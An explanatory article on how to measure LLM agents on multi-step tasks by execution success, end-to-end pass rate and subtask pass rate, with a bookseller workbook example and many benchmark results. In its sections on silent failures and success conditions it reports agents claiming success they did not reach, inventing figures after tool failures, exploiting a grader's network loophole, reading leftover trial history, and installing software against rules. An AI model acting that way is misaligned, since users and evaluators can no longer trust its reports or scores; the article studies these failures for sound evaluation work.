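# Execution success, end-to-end pass rate and subtask pass rate: measuring LLM agents on multi-step tasks

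## What the three metrics measure

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) together with software that lets it run code, call tools, edit files or click through a website, usually over many steps. *AI Agent Systems* (Xu, 2026), a survey of the field, describes such a system as a controller that turns a user's intent into procedures in code repositories, browsers, business software or robots. Researchers evaluate agents on jobs with several parts and commonly report one or more of three metrics. The execution success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent's actions run without an unhandled error. The end-to-end pass rate is the share of attempts that meet the whole success condition. The subtask pass rate is the share of the job's parts that the agent completes, whether or not it finishes the rest.

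The three metrics can differ widely on the same set of attempts, because code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, and an agent can complete most of a task and still produce a file the user can't use.

### Tasks, trials and graders

For example, a user might give an agent a workbook of a bookseller's orders and ask it to remove the duplicate orders, add a column with the revenue of each order, highlight the rows for database books, build a pivot table (a summary that the spreadsheet software computes by grouping rows) of revenue by month, and draw a chart from that table. This is a task, which consists of a starting state, an instruction and a success condition. The success condition here is that all five changes are present and correct. Each change is a subtask, a part of the task that can be checked separately. Papers also call subtasks checkpoints, milestones or subgoals.

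A trial is one attempt by an agent at one task. A language model's output varies from run to run, so two trials of the same task can end differently. Each trial produces a transcript, which is the full record of messages, actions and the environment's responses, and an outcome, which is the final state of the environment. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* illustrates the difference with a flight-booking agent. The agent may say at the end of the transcript that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether the airline's database contains a reservation. For the bookseller, the outcome is the saved workbook.

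A grader decides whether the work meets a check. It can be a program that compares cells, a second language model with a list of criteria, or a person. The harness is the software that runs the agent, limits its steps and retries, and records the results. Anthropic calls this the "evaluation harness" to distinguish it from the "agent harness", the software that turns a model into an agent. The scores therefore measure the model and its agent harness together, so the same model with different tools counts as a different agent.

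### Three numbers from the same trials

Suppose an evaluation consists of N trials. For trial i, let e be 1 if the agent's actions ran without an unhandled error and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 if the outcome met the whole success condition and 0 otherwise. The task has m subtasks, and the grader accepts d of them. Then:

$$\text{execution success rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}e_i \qquad\qquad \text{end-to-end pass rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

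$$\text{subtask pass rate}=\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{d_1}{m_1}+\frac{d_2}{m_2}+\dots+\frac{d_N}{m_N}\right)$$

*LOLPlay* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents in the video game League of Legends, computes its end-to-end and subtask rates in the same way, with one trial per task. If the environment fails to initialise, the trial earns no credit but stays in the denominator. Excluding such trials would produce a different rate, usually a higher one.

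Now let an agent try the workbook task three times.

In trial A, every line of code runs and four of the five changes are correct. The highlighting is wrong because the agent marks only the rows whose titles contain the word "database", so it misses a book on programming Microsoft Access, which is database software. *SheetAgent* (Chen, Zheng et al., 2024) uses nearly the same request as an example of a vague requirement, because no column marks the database books and the agent has to identify them from their titles.

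In trial B, the agent makes the first three changes correctly. Its code for the pivot table then refers to a column that does not exist, so the program crashes and the trial ends without a pivot table or a chart.

Trial C also produces an error, this time at the revenue column, because the workbook stores some prices as text. The agent reads the error message, converts the prices to numbers and completes all five changes.

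| Trial | Ran without an unhandled error | Whole task correct | Subtasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong rows highlighted | yes | no | 4 of 5 |
| B: crash at the pivot table | no | no | 3 of 5 |
| C: error, recovery, all correct | yes | yes | 5 of 5 |
| Rate over the three trials | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0.8 |

The execution success rate of 2/3 assumes that an error does not count against a trial if the agent recovers from it. If any error failed the trial, only trial A would pass and the rate would fall to 1/3. The end-to-end pass rate is also 1/3, but it comes from a different trial. Trial A would pass under the stricter rule even though its workbook has the wrong rows highlighted, while the only trial that completed the task correctly would fail. Any published execution success rate therefore needs to be accompanied by the rule the harness applied.

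Trial A is a silent failure because it raised no error but produced the wrong result. The execution success rate cannot detect this kind of fault. The end-to-end pass rate can, but it scores trials A and B both as zero, although A lacks some yellow cells and B lacks two whole pieces of work. The subtask pass rate separates them, but it can mislead too, since 0.8 suggests a fairly good agent when two of the three workbooks are not what the user asked for.

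The subtask formula above computes a share for each trial and averages the shares, so every trial has equal weight. Another method is to pool the subtasks, dividing the number completed across all trials by the total number, including any not attempted. In the workbook example both methods give 0.8 (12 of 15 when pooled), because every trial has five subtasks. When tasks differ in length, the results can differ. If an agent completes 2 of 2 subtasks on a short task and 3 of 10 on a long one, the average of the shares is 0.65 and the pooled rate is 5/12, or about 0.42. Two published subtask scores are therefore comparable only if they were averaged the same way. The one-sentence definition in *SheetAgent*, where Chen and colleagues count "the success rate of subtasks in each task", does not specify which method they used.

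### What "@1" means

Papers often write these metrics as Exec@1, Pass@1 and SubPass@1. The suffix comes from pass@k, a metric used in research on generating computer programs, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *SPoC* (Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues, 2019) translated pseudocode into full programs and judged the programs by running them on test cases. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's Codex model, credited *SPoC* with the method of generating k programs for a problem and counting the problem as solved if any of them passes.

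Computed that way, the Codex paper notes, pass@k can be very noisy. Its remedy is to generate a larger number n of programs, count the c that pass, and calculate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

averaged over problems. The fraction is the probability that k programs, drawn at random from the n without replacement, all fail. Setting k to 1 turns the fraction into (n − c)/n, and the whole expression into c/n. So Pass@1 is simply the share of attempts that succeed. For the workbook task, with three trials and one success, it is 1/3.

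Pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed, is stricter than pass@k. *Think Before You Act* (2026), a study of checks on an agent's decisions, estimates it as the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successful ones, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. At k = 1, both measures equal c/n, the mean success rate over individual runs.

An evaluator can therefore run each task ten times and average the results, which estimates the same "@1" quantity with less noise than a single run. The suffix also does not specify how many actions the agent may take within a trial. Trial C contains a failed action and a repair, and it is still one trial. Some benchmarks measure repair within a trial separately. *OpenHarmony Bench* (2026), which tests agents on building apps for the OpenHarmony operating system, reports both how often a project builds at the first attempt and how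 often it builds after the agent's permitted repairs.

A subtask score needs its own definition of "@k" when k is above 1, because a trial can be partly successful. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) defines MaxProgressRate@k as the highest share of subgoals that the agent reached in any of k trials. For the three workbook trials this is 1.0, because the agent reached every subgoal in trial C, while the ordinary average is 0.8. The two measures are equal when k = 1.

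### From program tests to spreadsheet agents

The end-to-end pass rate is based on functional correctness, which means judging a program by what it does when it runs. Earlier evaluations mostly compared the text of a generated program with a reference solution, using overlap scores such as BLEU, which came from machine translation. The Codex paper objected that a very large number of differently written programs do the same thing, and a text comparison gives most of them lower scores. It instead ran unit tests, small programs that check whether a piece of code returns the right results, and accepted only code that passed them all.

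Measures corresponding to all three metrics were in use for code by 2021. In *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 programming problems and scored models by "strict accuracy", the share of problems on which the program passes every test, and "test case average", the mean share of tests passed. They also counted syntax errors, which stop a program from running. Both scores use the same test results, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, but strict accuracy multiplies the results for each problem while the test case average takes their mean.

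Researchers disagreed from the start about whether to report the partial score. Hendrycks and colleagues kept it because the models of the time solved so few problems completely that strict accuracy could hide real improvement. They expected that research on more capable models might drop it. Two months later, in the Codex paper, Chen and colleagues chose not to use it because they thought it only reduced the variance of the measurements while strict accuracy was very low.

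*SheetCopilot* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2023) applied the approach to spreadsheet agents. Its Exec@1 is the proportion of solutions that execute without throwing exceptions, and its Pass@1 is the proportion that leave the spreadsheet in a state that completely fulfils the task, a criterion for which it cites the Codex paper. The grader checks the finished spreadsheet, not a function's return value as a unit test would. It compares only the properties that matter for the task, such as the axes of a requested chart, with those of several reference solutions, and a solution passes if it fully matches any one of them.

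*SheetAgent* (2024; conference proceedings 2025) kept both metrics and added SubPass@1. Chen and colleagues built a benchmark, SheetRM, with longer tasks. By their count, these average about five subtasks, compared with just under two for the SheetCopilot tasks. They argue that comparing final spreadsheets cannot judge each operation along the way, so they gave every task a checklist with separate checks. The new metric is meant, in their words, "to assess the instruction following capability", but a count of completed subtasks cannot establish that alone, since an agent may understand an instruction and lack the skill to carry it out.

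Partial scores for agents slightly predate the name SubPass@1. Earlier in 2024, *AgentBoard*, a benchmark with nine text-based environments, introduced a "progress rate" alongside the success rate and presented it as the first fine-grained measure of its kind.

### Other names for the same measures

Benchmarks outside spreadsheets use different labels, and what it means for an agent's work to "run" also differs. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests language models on resolving reported issues in real software projects by writing a patch, a file that lists edits to the code. *ScienceAgentBench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) requires agents to write complete data-analysis programs, and *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) requires them to reproduce published scientific claims. The table lists the terms from these and the earlier benchmarks beside the three metrics.

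| Metric | Name elsewhere | Used in | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution success rate | % Apply | *SWE-bench* | the patch applies to the codebase |
| Execution success rate | valid execution rate | *ScienceAgentBench* | the program runs and saves its output under the right file name |
| Execution success rate | final build success rate | *OpenHarmony Bench* | the project builds after any permitted repairs |
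| End-to-end pass rate | % Resolved | *SWE-bench* | the patch applies and all tests pass |
| End-to-end pass rate | success rate | *ScienceAgentBench* | the output meets the criteria for the task |
| End-to-end pass rate | full rate | *PAPERBENCHX* | the agent reproduces the claim fully |
| Subtask pass rate | test case average | *APPS* | share of tests passed |
| Subtask pass rate | progress rate | *AgentBoard* | intermediate progress towards the goal |
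| Subtask pass rate | subgoal success rate | *LOLPlay* | share of subgoals achieved |
| Subtask pass rate | partial score | *PAPERBENCHX* | credit for an incomplete reproduction |

The rows under each metric are related measures, but their values are not interchangeable. For example, "% Apply" is a much weaker condition than a program running to the end and saving a file, because a patch can apply to a codebase and still break it.

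An agent can also complete every subtask and still fail the task, if the plan leaves out something the user asked for. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) measures the two separately. Its "plan completion rate" is the share of plans in which the agent achieved every subgoal. For its "task success rate", a language model looks at the actions and the final web page and judges whether they satisfy the original instruction.

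The word "execution" causes the most confusion because its meaning varies by field. In text-to-SQL research, where a model translates a question into a database query, "execution accuracy" measures whether running the generated query returns the same result as running a reference query. A query that runs without error but returns the wrong rows scores zero, so this metric measures correctness and belongs with the end-to-end pass rate. In robotics, *From Language to Action* (2026) counts a trial as an "execution success" if the simulated world meets the task's requirements once the agent declares itself finished, even if the robot had to recover from an error. By that definition, trial A of the workbook task fails and only trial C succeeds, so "execution success" is 1/3 across the three trials, compared with an execution success rate of 2/3 in the spreadsheet sense.

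## Checking whether the agent's actions execute

Before measuring an execution success rate, an evaluator has to decide at what level an action counts as executed and how to treat trials that contain a repaired error, reach a limit or end because a server failed.

### Choosing the level

An action can fail at several points between the model's output and the finished file. The table shows these points for an agent that has to add the revenue chart to the bookseller's workbook.

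| Level | The action or run passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing | the harness can extract an action from the model's output | the agent describes the chart but issues no command |
| Tool name | the tool exists | the agent calls a chart tool that it made up |
| Schema | the arguments have the names and types that the tool requires | the agent leaves out the data range |
| Call | the tool returns without an error | the data range refers to a sheet that does not exist |
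| Run | the trial ends without an unhandled error | the script crashes and the agent does not repair it |
| Output | the expected file exists and opens | the script finishes but never saves the workbook |

*MCP-Bench* (2025), which gives agents access to 250 tools on 28 servers, computes separate rates for tool names, schemas and calls:

$$\text{valid name rate}=\frac{\text{calls to existing tools}}{\text{all calls}} \qquad \text{schema compliance}=\frac{\text{calls to existing tools with valid arguments}}{\text{calls to existing tools}}$$

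$$\text{execution success}=\frac{\text{calls that return a valid result without a runtime error}}{\text{all calls}}$$

Schema compliance has a smaller denominator than the other two, so an agent that invents tools loses nothing on it.

All three are rates per call, which look better than rates per trial. If each trial makes 20 calls, 99.1% of calls succeed and errors are independent, only 0.991²⁰, or about 83%, of trials contain no failed call. In practice errors may cluster, because an agent that misunderstands a tool can fail with it many times in a row, and more trials would then contain no failed call. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the rate per trial from the rate per call and has to count the trials with no failed call.

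*GitTaskBench* (2025), where agents solve practical tasks using open-source code repositories, checks the agent's output files. Its "execution completion rate" counts a task only if the expected files exist, are not empty and can be processed by the evaluation scripts, according to *EnvX* (2025), which presents an agent system evaluated on the benchmark. A program that runs to the end without saving anything therefore does not count.

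For a multi-step task, the run or output level is better for the main figure, because the user receives the result of the whole run. The lower levels are useful for finding out why runs fail.

### Deciding which trials count

Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks once each. In 70 trials, every action succeeds. In 12, the agent causes an error, repairs it and finishes. Another 5 trials end with an unhandled error, 6 reach the step limit, 4 end because the agent refuses the task, and 3 stop because the model provider's server fails. Each row of the next table adds one exemption to the row above it.

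| Rule | Calculation | Execution success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any error, limit, refusal or server fault fails the trial | 70/100 | 70% |
| Recovered errors do not count against the trial | 82/100 | 82% |
| Server faults leave the denominator | 82/97 | 85% |
| Refusals leave the denominator | 82/93 | 88% |
| Trials that reach the step limit leave the denominator | 82/87 | 94% |

The last exemption is hard to defend, because an agent that runs out of steps has not finished the task and the user gets nothing. A server fault, by contrast, is not evidence about the agent, so the evaluator should ideally rerun the trial and publish the number of reruns.

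Time-outs are harder to classify, since the cause may be a slow server or an agent stuck in a loop. *GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026), a benchmark of questions about professional workbooks, excludes provider failures and attempts that reach the 60-minute time-out. It grades an attempt that reaches the 200-turn limit as an empty response, which always fails. If two of an agent's five attempts at a task pass, two fail and one times out, excluding the time-out gives a pass rate of 50%, and counting it as a failure gives 40%. Excluding time-outs favours an agent that is slow on tasks it would have failed.

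A refusal raises no error, so a harness that checks only for errors will record it as a success. An agent that declined every task would then have an execution success rate of 100%. Excluding refusals can make the score unrepresentative if there are many of them. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) scores one model on 180 of 185 items because of abstentions, which makes little difference. But in *SilentProbe*, a test of how models use commercial web services, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.3 declined to call the tool in 44 of 72 attempts. They reported it as abstaining because a score on the other 28 would have described a minority of its behaviour. It is safest to report refusals as a separate count.

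Error codes do not always show what caused an error. When it received too many requests, one service in the same study returned code 400, which normally means that the request itself is wrong, instead of the standard 429. The researchers spaced out their calls and repeated every call that returned such an error, because only a request that was actually wrong would fail every time.

A program's exit code is ambiguous too. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build other agents, which then run on new inputs. A built agent could return a nonzero exit code, the usual sign of failure, because of a programming error, a failed external tool, or its own check rejecting its output. Nearly half of the runs that failed to execute crashed within one second. Most of the others ran for longer and ended when the agent's check found a fault and the agent reported it. An execution success rate counts these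 reported faults as failures, just like crashes, but counts a run as a success if the agent delivers faulty output without checking it.

### Errors that inform the agent

With most agents, the harness returns the result of each action to the model before the model chooses the next one. In *SheetCopilot*, Li and colleagues send run-time errors back to the model so that it can plan again. In *SheetAgent*, Chen and colleagues first run the model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and apply it to the real spreadsheet only if it raises no error. An error in the sandbox uses one step and leaves the user's file unchanged.

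An agent can learn things from such errors that the instruction left out. Suppose two agents have to convert the bookseller's prices to numbers. One tries the conversion, gets an error that mentions the entry "12.50 EUR", and changes its code to remove the currency. The other writes code that skips any price it can't convert, which causes no errors but leaves blank cells in the revenue column. A rule that counts every error would rank the second agent above the first.

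Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction*, trained models to try out tools before using them on the actual task. On a benchmark of web tools, a model with 7 billion parameters solved 66.4% of tasks after this training, compared with 61.5% after similar training without the trial calls and self-correction. In a separate comparison, removing only the trial phase lowered the score from 59.7% to 55.4%. They also warn that rewarding a model for the accuracy of its tool calls can lead it to make fewer trial calls. Developers who select agents by a strict execution rate could likewise end up with agents that make fewer trial calls. Trial calls that modify live data can do damage, so Gao and colleagues recommend sandboxes for high-stakes uses.

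How much an agent can learn from a rejected request depends on the error message. In the *SilentProbe* experiments, an intermediary service checked each request against a published schema before passing it on. All 113 of its rejections named the faulty parameter and listed the legal values. The 14 rejections from vendors contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400", so an agent could do little more than guess what was wrong.

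A sensible rule is to fail a trial only for errors still unhandled at the end, and to record the number of failed calls separately as a measure of efficiency. Calls with lasting effects, such as payments or deletions, need a stricter rule because the agent may be unable to undo them.

### What SheetCopilot's results show

In 2023, Li and colleagues compared three models on 20 of 221 spreadsheet tasks, and tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the cheapest to access, on all 221. They also tested a baseline that generates and runs code in VBA, Excel's built-in scripting language. The table's last column is the pass rate divided by the execution rate.

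| Tasks | Method | Exec@1 | Pass@1 | Correct among executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | SheetCopilot, GPT-4 | 65.0% | 55.0% | 85% |
| 20 | SheetCopilot, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 85.0% | 45.0% | 53% |
| 20 | SheetCopilot, Claude v1 | 80.0% | 40.0% | 50% |
| 221 | SheetCopilot, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 87.3% | 44.3% | 51% |
| 221 | Generated VBA code | 77.8% | 16.3% | 21% |

GPT-4 had the lowest execution rate of the three models but the highest pass rate. Li and colleagues found that it lost execution points mainly by exceeding the limit of 4,096 tokens (the word fragments a model processes) on difficult tasks, after getting the intermediate steps right. On most of those tasks, the other two models wrote short plans that ran but were wrong. However, GPT-4 passed only two more of the 20 tasks than GPT-3.5-Turbo (11 against 9).

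In the *SheetAgent* paper, Chen and colleagues report a different Pass@1 for the same VBA baseline, 37.1%, with the same Exec@1 of 77.8%. By that figure, 48% of executed runs would be correct, not 21%.

### Splitting the pass rate into two factors

The division in the last column comes from a simple identity. Let N be the number of trials, E the number that executed, and S the number that both executed and passed. Then

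$$\frac{S}{N}=\frac{E}{N}\times\frac{S}{E}$$

If every passing trial also counts as executed, S/N is the end-to-end pass rate, and so

$$\text{pass rate}=\text{execution rate}\times\text{share correct among executed trials}$$

Some benchmarks guarantee that only runs that execute successfully can pass. In *GitTaskBench*, a run that doesn't produce a usable file fails the execution check, so it can't pass the task. For *SheetCopilot*, the calculation assumes that no solution reached the correct final state and then failed with an exception.

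If the harness counts recovered errors as execution failures, a trial can pass without counting as executed, and dividing the pass rate by the execution rate no longer gives the share of executed trials that were correct. Under that strict rule, one of the three workbook trials counted as executed and a different one passed, so both rates were 1/3. Dividing them gives 100%, although the only executed trial was incorrect.

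Lost messages can break the condition as well. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes a "timeout-after-dispatch", in which a server carries out an action but the connection fails before the response reaches the agent. The harness sees an error although the outcome may be correct. An agent that simply repeats the call may book the flight twice. When passing trials can include unexecuted ones, the full expression has a second term:

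$$\text{pass rate}=\frac{E}{N}\times\frac{S}{E}+\frac{N-E}{N}\times\frac{U}{N-E}$$

where U is the number of trials that passed without counting as executed.

When the condition holds, we can use the two factors to tell which part of an agent a change improved. Li and colleagues varied the feedback that GPT-3.5-Turbo received on the 221 tasks but kept the documentation and usage examples the same.

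| Feedback to the model | Exec@1 | Pass@1 | Correct among executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 18.6% | 27% |
| Errors only | 92.8% | 23.5% | 25% |
| Description of the sheet only | 75.6% | 24.4% | 32% |
| Both | 87.3% | 44.3% | 51% |

Error messages alone raised the execution rate by 25 points and left the share correct among executed runs about the same. Adding a description of the current sheet lowered the execution rate slightly and doubled that share. This makes sense, because an error message helps only with mistakes that raise errors, and the agent has to look at the sheet to notice the rest. (An ablation of *SheetAgent* also contains a case in which execution rose while passes fell.)

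Agents can't be ranked fairly by the share correct among executed trials, because each agent is judged on a different set of tasks. GPT-4's 85% leaves out many of the difficult tasks on which it ran out of tokens. In *GameASG-Bench*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how large this effect can be. They asked agents to write 47 browser games and ran one agent with three different turn limits.

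| Turn limit | Games that reached evaluation | Games that met every requirement | Pass rate over all 47 | Pass rate among those evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 7 | 14.9% | 70.0% |
| 60 | 32 | 13 | 27.7% | 40.6% |
| 120 | 47 | 18 | 38.3% | 38.3% |

With more turns, the agent completed more games, but its pass rate among evaluated games fell by almost half. Judging by the last column alone would favor the shortest turn limit, which produced the fewest working games.

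Generous limits account for fewer failures. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tests whether coding agents can keep building on their own code, found that few failures came from running out of time. Agents gave the time budget as a reason for stopping in only 3% of 2,157 sampled final reports. Failing agents mostly stopped early and reported success.

### Execution rates of newer agents

*MCP-Bench* concluded in 2025 that "basic execution has largely converged" among models. Later benchmarks with very different tasks show the same gap between executing without errors and producing correct results. In *RepoMod-Bench* (2026), coding agents modernise 21 code repositories, and the benchmark measures whether the new code builds and how many tests it passes. The table compares these results with those of *SheetAgent* and *GameASG-Bench*.

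| Benchmark | Agents | Execution measure | Correctness measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MCP-Bench* | 20 models | 86.2–99.1% of calls succeed | task fulfilment of 0.26–0.68 |
| SheetRM | SheetAgent with OpenAI's o1 | 96.2% of runs | 62.5% of tasks |
| *RepoMod-Bench* | four coding agents | 95.2–100% of repositories build | pass rate of 30.4–48.2% |
| *GameASG-Bench* | nine coding agents | 100% of games reach evaluation | 14.9–55.3% of games meet every requirement |

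The correctness measures are not equivalent. In *MCP-Bench*, a language model scores task fulfilment. In *RepoMod-Bench*, individual repositories have pass rates such as 87.2%, so partly correct repositories earn credit. In each row, however, the best agents' execution rate is at or near its maximum, and their correctness is well below it.

Execution rate no longer distinguishes agents once they are all near 100%. All nine agents in *GameASG-Bench* have the same rate of delivery and completed evaluation, although their successful games range from 7 for MiniMax-M3 to 26 for GPT-6 Astra. The product formula also shows that when Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with o1 in *SheetAgent*, most of the gain came from correctness. The execution rate rose from 92.4% to 96.2%, while the share of executed runs that were correct rose from 34% to 65%.

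This ceiling applies to what those benchmarks count as execution, and failures can return under harder conditions. In *AgentSWE*, some of the built agents crashed when reading new inputs or tried to install software where the rules forbade it. Of the 113 runs that executed and received a grade, 33 broke a requirement serious enough to cap their score.

### Silent failures

The wrong highlighting in trial A was a silent failure. Others could occur in the workbook task in at least three ways.

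The agent's code may swallow an exception, which means it catches an error and carries on without reporting it. For example, if the revenue calculation skips prices stored as text, the script finishes normally but leaves those rows blank. To detect this, the harness can log every exception, including those the code handles, and compare the number of revenue figures with the number of orders.

The code may also use a valid but wrong cell range. If the orders occupy rows 2 to 301 and the agent fills in the revenue formula only as far as row 201, the spreadsheet software reports no error. The pivot table and chart then omit the revenue of 100 orders. Checking the last row, or comparing the total with one the grader computes independently, will reveal the missing rows.

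Finally, a tool may return "ok" without changing anything. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) defines a silent failure of an API (an interface through which programs call a service) as a response with a success status whose content does not answer the request. Reading the value back from the saved file or database can reveal a write that the service ignored. The read may need repeating after a pause, because some systems show the old value for a while after a successful change.

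*SilentProbe* gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for the seniority level "vp" at companies with "51,200" employees (the service's notation for 51 to 200) returned 28,417 people. When "vp" was replaced with "vice_president", the search returned no one. When the range was written as "51-200", it returned 160,884 people, the same number as with no range, so the service had discarded the filter. All of these calls returned a success code.

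The researchers turned this comparison into a general test. They call the service without the parameter, with a valid value, and with a variant that a model might plausibly write. If the variant gives the same result as the valid value, the service processed it correctly. If it gives the same result as the call without the parameter, the service dropped it. If only the variant gives an empty result, that is also a silent failure. They have to leave out parameters that make no difference even with a valid value, since the test can't show whether the service used or dropped the variant.

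Across services from 27 vendors, 44 of 61 malformed values failed silently when the rule for legal values appeared only in a written description. None of the 111 malformed values failed silently when the rule was in the machine-readable schema. The intermediary service the researchers used raised 110 of those 111 errors, which supports their explanation, since software can enforce only the rules it can read. However, the researchers are affiliated with the company that provides the intermediary, and the services available through it are not a random sample.

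They then gave ordinary search tasks to twelve models. In 94 runs that ended with an empty result, the agents tried another value in 12% and never found one that worked. In 41% of these runs the agent told the user that no matching records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. The researchers chose the parameters because their legal values were poorly documented, so these rates do not estimate how often agents meet silent failures in normal use. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) also reports fabricated answers, in 6–26% of affected runs, from tests that inject faults into tools.

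*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measures how many failed tasks are "false successes", where the agent says it has completed the task but the state of the environment shows otherwise. In 9,876 customer-service trials with models from eight families, false successes made up 44–52% of failures in domains where only the agent could act on the system, and 3% in a domain where a simulated user could also check the state. On AppWorld, a set of tasks in personal apps, they made up 75.8% of failures among agents that explicitly signal completion. Because these are shares of failures, an agent that rarely fails could have a high share and still mislead few users.

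The component that caused a silent failure can be hard to identify. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse collection of tools, argues for examining the whole chain of agent, wrapper (the code that connects the agent to a service), API and tool. For example, the wrapper may remove a warning that the service returned, or the agent may ignore a correct result.

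Checking the environment after every action can help find the step at which a run went wrong. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this while training agents. In its example, the user wants a wake-up alarm moved earlier and all other alarms disabled. If the agent reads the list of alarms and then declares the task complete, its call has succeeded but it has passed none of the checks. Changing the time passes one check, though a later mistake could undo the change. A step that passes no new check may still be necessary, since the agent has to read the list before it can change anything.

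Comparing calls or looking for unchanged data will still miss some errors. In another *SilentProbe* experiment, models had to search for certified pre-owned cars on a service whose documentation listed only "used or new". In all 23 calls, the models searched for used cars, although the service also accepted a code for certified ones. The service returned what the models requested, and the results looked plausible, so only checking them against the user's original instruction could show that they were the wrong cars.

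## Deciding whether the whole task succeeded

To calculate an end-to-end pass rate, an evaluator needs a success condition, a rule that sorts final outcomes into passes and failures. Mistakes in this rule don't average out over more trials, because the grader repeats them.

### Writing the success condition

The success condition should describe the outcome, because agents often report success when they have failed. *From Language to Action* tests agents that control a simulated household robot, and compares each agent's report of whether it succeeded with the final state of the simulation. On a task that required swapping a mug and a cube, a heavily compressed version of DeepSeek V3.1 succeeded in 75.5% of 306 trials but reported success in all of them. GPT-4.1 succeeded in 44.4% of its trials and also overestimated its success. Claude 4 Sonnet succeeded in every trial, so it had no failures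 to misreport. False reports could also affect later trials, because the agents saved each attempt to memory with their own verdict and might then reuse a failed plan.

For the bookseller's workbook, the grader should therefore open the saved file and ignore the agent's closing message. The table lists one possible set of checks.

| Requested change | Check on the saved workbook | What the instruction must specify |
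|---|---|---|
| Remove duplicate orders | each order appears once and none is missing | what makes two orders duplicates |
| Add revenue | each row equals price × quantity, to the nearest cent | the column heading, if the grader searches for it |
| Highlight database books | those rows have a fill colour and no others do | the colour, if only one will pass |
| Build a pivot table | monthly totals match those the grader computes | which date determines the month |
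| Draw a chart | the chart plots the monthly revenue | the chart type, if the grader checks it |
| None | all other cells and sheets are unchanged | that new sheets are allowed but existing data must stay as it is |

Each check should accept every valid solution. A check on the highlighting should accept any visible colour unless the user asked for yellow, and a check on a number should allow a tolerance. Anthropic describes a grader for CORE-Bench, a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, that rejected "96.12" because the reference answer was "96.124991…". Claude Opus 4.5's score on this benchmark rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed the grading and some unclear tasks and gave the model a less restrictive agent harness. Only part of the increase therefore came from the grader.

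The instruction also has to state everything the grader checks. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, found that a task could ask for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it at a specific path. Anthropic also mentions tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which agents were told to reach a certain score but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instruction failed and those that ignored it did better.

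The instruction can leave out steps that the agent can work out for itself. Identifying the database books from their titles is part of the task, but the agent cannot work out an arbitrary file path, so the instruction must state it. Anthropic suggests asking whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same verdict on an attempt, and whether they could pass the task themselves.

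To prove that a task is solvable, the evaluator should produce a reference solution and run it through the grader. For *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026), a benchmark of business spreadsheet tasks, each task went to two experts who had not helped build it, and they solved it using only the instruction and the input file. If their workbooks differed from the reference, the team revised the task. For all 321 published tasks, the solutions agreed within three rounds.

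A reference solution shows only that one correct answer passes. Three more tests are worth running. The grader should fail the untouched workbook and a workbook with one deliberate mistake, and it should pass a correct workbook with a different layout.

According to Anthropic, if a frontier model never passes a task in many trials, such as 100, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard. A task that agents always pass may also be faulty. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, noticed that agents always passed one kind of attack in CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to make a web application contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it directly over a shared network. Closing this route lowered their success rate by 10%.

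Every trial should start from a fresh copy of the environment. In some of Anthropic's internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the change history that earlier trials had left behind.

### How much of the final state to compare

*SheetCopilot* compares only the properties a task needs. This lets the agent choose its own layout, but the grader does not detect damage elsewhere, so an agent that draws the right chart but deletes the bookseller's customer list would pass.

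The alternative is to compare the whole final state with a reference. According to Zhu and colleagues, tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, does this and also searches the agent's answers for required text. If an agent rebooks the right passenger but also cancels someone else's ticket, the database no longer matches the reference. But if two flights meet the customer's request equally well and the reference contains only one, an agent that books the other wrongly fails. For state comparisons, Zhu and colleagues recommend including every final state that a successful agent could reach, checking parts of the environment that the task should not affect, and making the required state complex enough that an agent can't reach it by a trivial change.

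Even a long list of acceptable states can omit a solution that the designers did not foresee. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy. Anthropic considers its solution better for the user than the expected one. (Whether an agent should get credit for using a loophole depends on which rules it had to follow.)

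*SpreadsheetBench 2* reports a "modification" score, which is the average share of target cells with the correct value. It also reports "accuracy", the share of tasks in which every cell in the workbook matches the reference, including cells the agent should have left alone. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models tested, got an average of 77.2% of target cells right on the 297 tasks that have both scores, but only 97 of its workbooks (32.7%) matched completely.

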